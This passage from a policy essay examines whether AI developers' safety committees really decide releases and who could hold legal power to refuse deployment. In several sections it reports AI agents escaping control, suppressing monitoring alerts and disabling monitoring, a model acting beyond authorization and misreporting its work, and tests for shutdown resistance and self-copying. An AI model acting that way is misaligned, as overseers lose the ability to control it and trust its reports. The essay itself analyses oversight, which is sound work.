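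Any of these remedies could encourage developers to write vaguer rules, because a company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" has no numerical limit that it would need permission to loosen. Evaluators can discourage this by listing vague promises as untestable, and a state could set minimum standards that developers can't change.

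## Detecting governance that exists only on paper

Larkmoor's engineers started rolling out its autumn release over the weekend, before the safety committee approved it. State minimum standards and outside approval of rule changes would not have helped, because the model was under every limit the company had ever set. A company whose committee really decides would have the same charter and signed minutes, so an evaluator has to look for evidence that only a working committee would leave.

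### Structures detached from practice

Sociologists described this kind of committee long before AI developers had any. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because regulators, investors and the public expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. If the official rules get in the way, the organisation keeps them for show and works as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. One of their examples was schools, which check teachers' certificates carefully but seldom inspect the teaching.

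Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Larkmoor's committee members may sincerely believe that they decide on releases, because no release has ever gone ahead against their vote, but they have never voted no.

Lauren Edelman studied a similar pattern in employment law. The US civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but left employers to work out what compliance involved. Her paper *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) describes how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, policies and complaint procedures, which showed attention to the law without necessarily changing who got hired or promoted. This symbolic compliance can become partly real, since the staff of a new office may use it to win changes. But *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) found that judges increasingly treated the existence of these structures as evidence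 of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. A refusal authority could likewise accept the existence of a safety committee as evidence of safety without checking whether the committee works.

Auditors avoid it by checking separately whether a control is well designed and whether it operates effectively. A control is any step meant to prevent or catch an error, such as a second signature on a large payment. It is well designed if it would work when people with enough skill and authority carry it out as written. It operates effectively if such people did carry it out that way throughout the period being audited. Companies that handle other firms' data can commission a report on their controls, known in the United States as SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers design on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation, usually over several months. Larkmoor's rule that the committee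 must approve every release would do fairly well in a Type 1 report, but in a Type 2 report the auditors would also have to include what happened that weekend.

The US Justice Department applies this distinction in its guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Prosecutors assess whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, has the resources and power to function, and works in practice. They use their findings when deciding whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek.

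The same questions suit a safety committee. A prosecutor usually asks them after the misconduct, knowing roughly what went wrong, but an evaluator at an AI developer hopes to ask them before any disaster and so has to work from ordinary decisions. The evaluator can answer much of the question about design by reading the committee's charter, but the other two questions take more work.

### Following a warning to the decision

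The evaluator chooses several past releases, or all of them if there were only four in the year. For each release, she starts with the warnings staff raised and traces what happened to each one. If she started with the committee's minutes, she would see only the warnings that reached the committee.

Suppose a Larkmoor tester wrote that a model had given usable laboratory steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Her manager summarized this as "some residual risk in rare cases", and the committee saw a slide with a green box marked "Biology". The committee made a reasonable decision based on the slide, but it never considered the tester's warning.

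Staff sometimes raise concerns that turn out to be wrong, so a rejected warning is not a failure in itself. The evaluator looks for a reason written down at the time, and for any change to the release, such as a delay, a narrower launch or a new safeguard. She also checks whether the launch could have happened without the committee. If one engineer can start a rollout alone, the committee's approval is only a custom. Deployment software can keep staff from forgetting to seek approval by requiring a code that only the committee can issue.

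A trace like this can find a model that was deployed before its safety review, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, but in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about this in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker.

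The launch went ahead even though the safety board existed, its review was compulsory and someone had given a warning. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes The New Yorker's account of how Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about "the breach" from an employee who took her aside after a board meeting. Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. An evaluator with access to both boards' records could have found that discrepancy quickly.

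A warning also came from outside. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's forum in November 2022, almost three months before the chatbot became notorious for a disturbing conversation with a New York Times columnist. A full trace would establish who at either company read the complaint.

Campbell testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk and that she was concerned about the precedent. The episode is good evidence that the joint board could not stop a partner that wanted to launch. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, because Microsoft ran the test, and it cannot show how well OpenAI's present committees work, because they were formed later. Campbell was also a witness for Musk, who owns a competitor. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. However, the lawsuit was about whether the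 company had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Microsoft should have waited.

### Launch dates, money and the power to overrule

The evaluator then puts the safety reports on one timeline with the company's commercial commitments, such as contracts, advertising bookings and messages to customers. She needs to know whether a bad safety result could still have changed the launch plan. A planned date proves little by itself, because no company can organise a launch without one.

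OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a debatable case. The Decoder reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week. An OpenAI representative quoted by the Sun Journal replied that leaders had foreseen the tight schedule in April and agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. The team also held rehearsals and had human testers ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the fallback plan was real, the tests could still have changed which model OpenAI launched, even though the date was fixed. An evaluator could check whether engineers had the earlier version ready that week, and whether anyone had decided in advance what would count as alarming.

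A timeline can also show whether committee members had time to think. If Larkmoor's committee received a 180-page report at 6 p.m. on Sunday and voted at 9 a.m. on Monday, a member reading at two minutes a page would have needed six of those 15 hours to read it.

Budgets are harder to interpret than dates. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to compare a company's spending on finding business opportunities with its spending on finding risks. In 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power.

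Those percentages may be measured against different totals. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after the promise, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total, and the company would have kept its word. But Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, complained, and the chief technology officer reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. This suggests that the team received less than it was promised. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it reserved its better hardware for profitable work. Records of who used which computers would settle both points.

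The evaluator also needs to know who can overrule whom, which an organisation chart may not show. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Because the group cannot refuse a release, the evaluator should count how often it recommended against one and how often the leaders followed that advice.

OpenAI has further oversight above its management. The 2025 agreement with California that cleared its restructuring requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Directors' other roles affect how independent such oversight can be. According to The New Yorker, all but one of the directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also sit on the for-profit company's board. This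 overlap helps directors stay informed, but it also means that the people who would stop a launch are responsible for the business pursuing it.

### Asking people separately

Access to staff lets the evaluator compare the official account with what employees think would happen. She interviews an engineer, a safety tester, a product manager and a committee member separately, and asks each of them who could have stopped the last release, when they last saw someone try, and what happened to that person. If each names a different decider, nobody has explained the process to them. If all four name the head of sales, they know who decides, and the charter is wrong about who that is.

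Managers can coach staff to give matching answers, so details that an evaluator can check against records are worth more than opinions that staff share. If an engineer at Larkmoor remembers starting the rollout on Saturday morning, the evaluator can easily check this, because the deployment system will have recorded the time.

### A decision that cost the company something

The Justice Department asks whether a company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of compliance concerns. For an AI developer, the equivalent is giving up a release that it wanted and could have sold. Delaying a minor feature is weaker evidence, because a committee can do that without much resistance.

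Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. She also faulted how the model reported its work to users. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though it was better at finishing tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could continue without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

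OpenAI abandoned the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad safety test results, a day before the annual conference where it usually presents new products. This is the best public evidence that safety tests can change an OpenAI release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

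The decision still leaves some doubt about how OpenAI's governance works. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement. An assistant that misreports what it has done is also a poor product, so a company with no safety committee might have held it back too. The decision also came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when public scrutiny was high. To find out how much the safety process contributed, an evaluator would ask who first recommended against the release, whether anyone senior disagreed and what reasons the decision-makers recorded.

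### An unannounced drill

Past decisions may not show how a company would handle a new emergency, so the evaluator can stage a harmless one. Two weeks before a Larkmoor launch, she gives a junior tester a realistic but false result, such as a safeguard failing in nine attempts out of ten. She then records how long the result takes to reach someone with the power to stop the launch, and whether that person stops it. In a simpler drill, she calls the on-duty engineer at three in the morning and asks him to shut down a test model.

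One senior person outside the decision chain has to know about each drill and be able to end it before it affects customers. Staff have to delete the false result from the safety records afterwards. Larkmoor should never punish an employee for stopping a launch over a warning that turned out to be a drill, because the next warning may be real.

California's expert panel recommended that the state require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down models in an emergency, CalMatters reports. A scheduled demonstration would show that the shutdown switch works, but only a surprise drill would also show whether the person on duty knows where it is and feels free to use it. Such a drill is a good test of whether warnings get through. But because stopping a launch for an afternoon costs little, it is a poor test of whether executives would give up a year's revenue in response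 to a warning.

### Forty reviews and no refusals

Suppose Larkmoor's committee has reviewed 40 releases and approved them all. If 10% of releases deserved refusal and a working committee would have refused every one of them, its chance of approving all 40 is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If only 5% deserved refusal, the chance is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The table also covers a lower rate and shorter records.

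| Share of releases that deserve refusal | Chance of no refusals in 4 reviews | In 12 reviews | In 40 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 81% | 54% | 13% |
| 2% | 92% | 78% | 45% |

A developer with four major releases a year needs ten years to reach 40 reviews, so most real records are too short to reveal much.

The 1.5% figure is also not the chance that the committee works. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking the committee is equally likely to work or to be a formality that never refuses anything. After 40 approvals, the chance that it works falls from 50% to 1.5% if 10% of releases deserved refusal, to 11% if 5% did, and to 31% if 2% did. Nobody knows which of these rates is right, and the evaluator's conclusion depends largely on which one she picks.

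A strict committee may never refuse a release, because engineers who expect it to reject an unsafe model will repair or withdraw the model before the review. It can also approve a release on conditions that remove the danger. A committee that is only a formality may occasionally refuse a release, for example when management already wanted to cancel the model. The number of refusals therefore doesn't prove by itself whether a committee is strict. The evaluator should also count withdrawals, delays and conditions. Forty approvals with none of these would be much more suspicious, though the models could still have been safe.

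### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his office alleges OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

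If staff saw an alert and carried on, the monitoring worked but the people responsible did not act on it, whereas if no alert reached them, the monitoring itself was at fault. Alert logs, together with messages from the people on duty, could show which happened.

The lawsuit's incident count comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The count suggests that OpenAI's controls failed often. It also shows that OpenAI was tracking these failures, whereas a developer that reports no incidents may not have looked for any.

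Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An evaluator therefore could not treat a month without alerts as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state's complaint disputes that last point, describing OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

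The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, so an order to change its practices would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size. The case could also force OpenAI to hand over internal messages and launch records, which would be better evidence about its culture than either side's statements.

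### The four layers of the White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of controls and audits, which National Law Review summarises. The right-hand column below gives examples of evidence that each layer is operating. The Accord does not call for this evidence.

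| Layer | What the company should do | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment | Alerts that led someone to stop a run, with the times |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Findings that managers disliked, and the dates of the repairs |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Unfavourable reports by an evaluator the company hired again |
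| Independent board committee | Oversee the reports and ensure that the company deals with problems | A launch that directors delayed or changed after reading a report |

The design is sensible, and companies in finance and healthcare use similar ones. But Larkmoor could sign the Accord and keep launching at weekends. The Accord is voluntary, sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require anyone to publish an audit, and leaves open what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

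The layers may also be less independent than they look, and they add little to each other if they miss the same problems. If the internal team, the auditor and the directors all rely on the same monitoring records, and the monitoring misses 30% of problems, the four layers, counting the monitoring itself, will together miss at least 30%.

ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements with outside assessors as support for its commitments under the Accord. The Accord suggests that turning the four steps into law over time may make sense. A law that required only the four structures would invite the kind of symbolic compliance Edelman described.

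### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The Boeing 737 MAX had all the usual layers of oversight, with a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), above them. Amodei wants an AI regulator modelled on the FAA, so the agency's failure with the MAX is relevant to his proposal. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers, called authorised representatives, check their employer's work on its behalf. It certified the MAX in March 2017, after Boeing had gone through the required analyses, test flights and approvals. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

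The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how this happened and published its final report in September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied reported undue pressure.

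An evaluator who read only the certification documents would have learned none of this. Tracing the simulator result forward would have shown her where the warning stopped being passed on. Comparing the Southwest contract with the decisions on pilot training would have shown a strong reason to play MCAS down, and private interviews would probably have revealed the pressure on staff. The right test result is easier to pick out after two crashes than it would have been beforehand, among thousands of others, but the contract and the survey would have looked worrying at the time.

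Delegation could work. US airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system in the decade before the crashes, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA could. The problem was that the representatives depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Moving the decision to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem, since the House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who may serve as a representative and banned companies from interfering with the representatives' work.

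### Could the audit become a ritual too?

Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's system of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations reorganise to make themselves easy to audit. The resulting reports reassure people, but the work doesn't change. Meyer and Rowan had similarly predicted that an organisation whose formal rules are decoupled from its actual work would turn inspections into ceremonies, because a real inspection might expose the gap.

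AI developers would learn how to pass these tests. Larkmoor could decide privately to launch a model, then hold the committee's vote before telling customers the date. It could also record a polite disagreement in every set of minutes and refuse one model a year that it did not want to sell anyway. Some of this pretence would do good, because making engineers wait for the vote would give the committee a chance to refuse the launch, which it did not have in the autumn. The rest would make the audit worthless if evaluators used the same checklist every year.

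Evaluators can make pretence harder by choosing the releases themselves, varying the tests and relying on records that staff kept for other purposes. They can also keep the audit small, since examining three releases closely takes less of the safety team's time than collecting signatures for 30 and is more likely to uncover a warning that disappeared. The calculation about refusals also applies to auditors. An audit firm that has examined 40 committees and found every one effective should have to explain that result, and a second firm should re-examine some of its cases.

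Power's criticism still applies to the decision that matters most. A committee that once held back an upgrade may still approve a dangerous model if the company's survival depends on selling it. No drill can reproduce the pressure committee members would feel when voting on the future of their own employer.

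## Who could hold the power to refuse deployment

A company that badly needs to sell a dangerous model may also ignore an outside evaluator's warning. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers then fixed, but a few successes don't show how often findings lead to action. Harvard researchers tried to count how often they do in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026.

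The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk.

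The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company published a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

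This definition misses any repair that a developer made privately or announced without crediting the evaluator. Such repairs are probably common, because a company has little reason to publicize a flaw it has just fixed in its safeguards. But developers would have had to fix 137 of the 154 without saying so to bring the unanswered share below 10%. The count also leaves out findings in confidential reports, and developers may respond to those better or worse.

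The results support a duty to respond more directly than they support a power to refuse. For example, a law could require developers to answer every significant finding within 30 days without letting anyone stop a release. That would help when a developer has overlooked a finding, but not when it disagrees with the finding and releases the model anyway. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including compulsory repairs. Rubio-Licht goes further and argues that a developer whose model fails should have to make it safe or keep it off the market.

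### Four acts that people call refusal

Larkmoor's March model, which solved 31% of the biology tasks against a limit of 20%, could meet four different kinds of refusal.

| Act | Effect on Larkmoor | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a certificate | It can release the model, but without the certificate | Larkmoor can release the model |
| Denying a permit before release | It may not release the model | The model stays off the market |
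| Ordering a withdrawal | It must stop offering a model it has already released | The model stays on sale |
| Emergency shutdown | It must stop running the model at once, possibly inside the company too | The model keeps running |

The last column shows what happens when the authority is slow or short of staff. A permit office then delays safe models along with dangerous ones, whereas an office that can only order withdrawals leaves both on sale. The choice also affects who has to produce evidence, because a developer applying for a permit has to persuade the authority, while an authority that wants to withdraw a product usually has to justify doing so.

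When certification is voluntary, a missing certificate stops a release only if someone else requires one, such as a hospital that will not buy an uncertified model or an insurer that will not cover it. California's SB 813 creates verifiers for this kind of voluntary certification. Only an emergency order that covered testing could have helped in the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Seven possible holders

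| Who would decide | Trigger | What the decision could stop | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate, for example after evaluating the model | The supply of a general-purpose model in the European Union | In force, with fines available since August 2026 |
| US Secretary of Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model | Bill, in committee in September 2026 |
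| A federal testing centre or licensed verifiers, under Third Way's plan | The model fails a review before launch | Release in the United States | Think-tank proposal |
| US Department of Energy, under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer does not take part in federal testing | Deployment of models above a computing threshold | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | The service has not passed a security assessment and filing | Generative AI services for the Chinese public | In force since August 2023 |
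| An industry standards body, as Demis Hassabis proposes | The model does badly in the body's tests | Members' releases, if members or a law give it that power | Proposal, with companies in talks in September 2026 |
| California officials, under the state's November report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious loss of control | The operation of a dangerous model | Recommendation |

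### Checks before release

China has the most practical experience with this kind of check. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice the company can't launch a chatbot until the regulator accepts it. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to write at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000. The model must answer at least 90% of the sample acceptably.

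By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, so a government can check models before release without halting an industry. However, the standard mostly covers content, especially political content, so experience with it provides little evidence about whether officials could judge how much a model would help someone build a weapon. The rules also don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

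The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI models for catastrophic dangers. The department oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

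As introduced, though, the bill bans deployment only when a developer fails to cooperate. If Larkmoor handed over everything and its model did terribly on the tests, the department could report this to Congress, but the bill itself would not stop the launch.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes a review to answer a question that currently goes unanswered: "Is this model safe to release?" Developers could not release a model that failed the review. Decisions to block a release would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models before everyone else.

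Sexton offers two candidates for the reviewer. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It could use classified information more easily than a private firm, but he says its $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing and asks for at least $100 million a year. He also worries that it would be slow, because developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. The alternative is to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which might work faster but would take fees from the companies they review.

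According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), the White House considered a weaker review in May 2026, in which intelligence and cybersecurity officials would oversee a review of new models before release but might not be able to block them. Hatheway objects that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. Such a review could still help officials prepare for a model's risks, but it would not protect the public from a developer that releases the model anyway.

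### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union does not require approval before release. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check a developer's compliance when its documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk that affects the Union as a whole, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

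Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make binding any commitments the developer offers there.

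These are the most far-reaching powers already in force over dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models. But the Commission acts on models in the European market, so it can do little about one that a company in California is still testing. Its process, which goes from documents to evaluation to dialogue, is also too slow for agents that break into another company's systems within days.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

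The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 as the successor to their Great American AI Act draft, would allow quicker action than the European rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use.

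The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in federal court in Washington.

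Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over the previous three years would need an IVO. But the emergency power would cover anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A smaller company's model could therefore be subject to an order without an IVO to warn the Secretary about it, although the company would still have to report serious incidents.

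Much depends on how a court reads the word "imminent". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to, among other harms, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the harm can be years away, which would cover many dangerous models. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and strike down an order against a model that nobody was about to misuse.

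Under the Act, IVOs would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If the courts read the Act narrowly, Larkmoor could be free to launch a model that failed this test, as long as the IVO decided that no catastrophe was imminent. Sexton similarly criticizes the Act for never requiring an IVO or the government to decide whether a particular model should reach the public.

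The office that would run the scheme also looks weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates a new Under Secretary of Commerce in a single line of its definitions. It adds that the post comes with no Senate confirmation, no authorised budget and no special power to hire experts. The earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

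The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill's division of labour, in which specialist firms carry out the assessments and Commerce licenses the firms and intervenes only if a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI also backs the bill, according to Rubio-Licht. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending in a House committee.

### What happened to Fable 5

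The US government has already taken a model off the market without any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which, Sexton writes, effectively suspended access worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed.

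Nobody outside could check whether the jailbreak was dangerous or whether moving quickly was right. Anthropic had recently fallen out with the Department of War, and Sexton asks whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, would have received the same treatment. He concludes that the US government already has a veto over AI releases, but an unpredictable one.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In a case like Fable 5, that would have forced the government to give reasons or to claim a different ground, such as protecting military technology. A refusal authority therefore has to limit the state as well as the developer, and a law that creates one but leaves officials informal ways to restrict models will limit only the developer.

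### A standards body run by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States lead in creating a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion matters because the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. An AI body without such a law behind it could publish a bad result, withhold a certificate, and perhaps expel Larkmoor, but Larkmoor could still release its model.

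With such a law, the body could attract staff who know the technology, and it could update its tests faster than a ministry could. But its members would help set the standards for their own products and their competitors'. Government supervision eases that conflict of interest, and in the United States it may be legally necessary. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because letting a private body make that decision alone was probably unconstitutional. A private AI body that could shut a developer out of the market would face the same legal challenge.

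### California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*

California's report of November 2026 combines several of these powers. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the report in September, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a means of shutting models down. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) called the new order a "change of tune". According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

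The state, rather than each developer, would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests and run them throughout training, development and deployment. They would have access to the models and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise.

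According to CalMatters, the report recommends only that California consider having officials assign evaluations. A later law could therefore license IVOs and still let developers choose among them. The report also proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. If the surcharge is a percentage, it will add most to the price of the most thorough audits, so a flat levy on developers would be a better way to fund it.

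Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly supports the plan, says developers would carry the burden of proof. Suppose Larkmoor's test logs are missing, so an IVO cannot confirm that the company stayed under a state limit. In an ordinary lawsuit, the state would have to prove a violation, and the missing logs would help Larkmoor. Under the plan, they would count against it, and a court could forbid further model development until Larkmoor showed that it had complied. That makes the court a powerful refusal authority too, since it could stop the next model as well as the current one.

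In an emergency, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, and if the developer was not already dealing with it. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

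The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to prepare for such orders by drawing up containment plans with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent evaluators would regularly test these plans, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to another server. According to the article, a complete shutdown would be a last resort, and models already running on servers outside the developer's control would be hard to disable.

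The governor's summary does not list a permit that developers would need before each release. Larkmoor could therefore launch its March model while an IVO was still disputing the 14% figure, unless a court had already set conditions or officials saw an emergency. In this respect, California's plan is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Third Way's proposal.

California would also gain a power over development that the other plans lack. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they use for AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. The cap is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. If 30,000 of a company's 100,000 chips were running AI researchers, a cap of 20% would force it to move 10,000 to other work. Wiblin warns that the law will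 have to define AI research so that companies can't escape the cap by relabelling the research.

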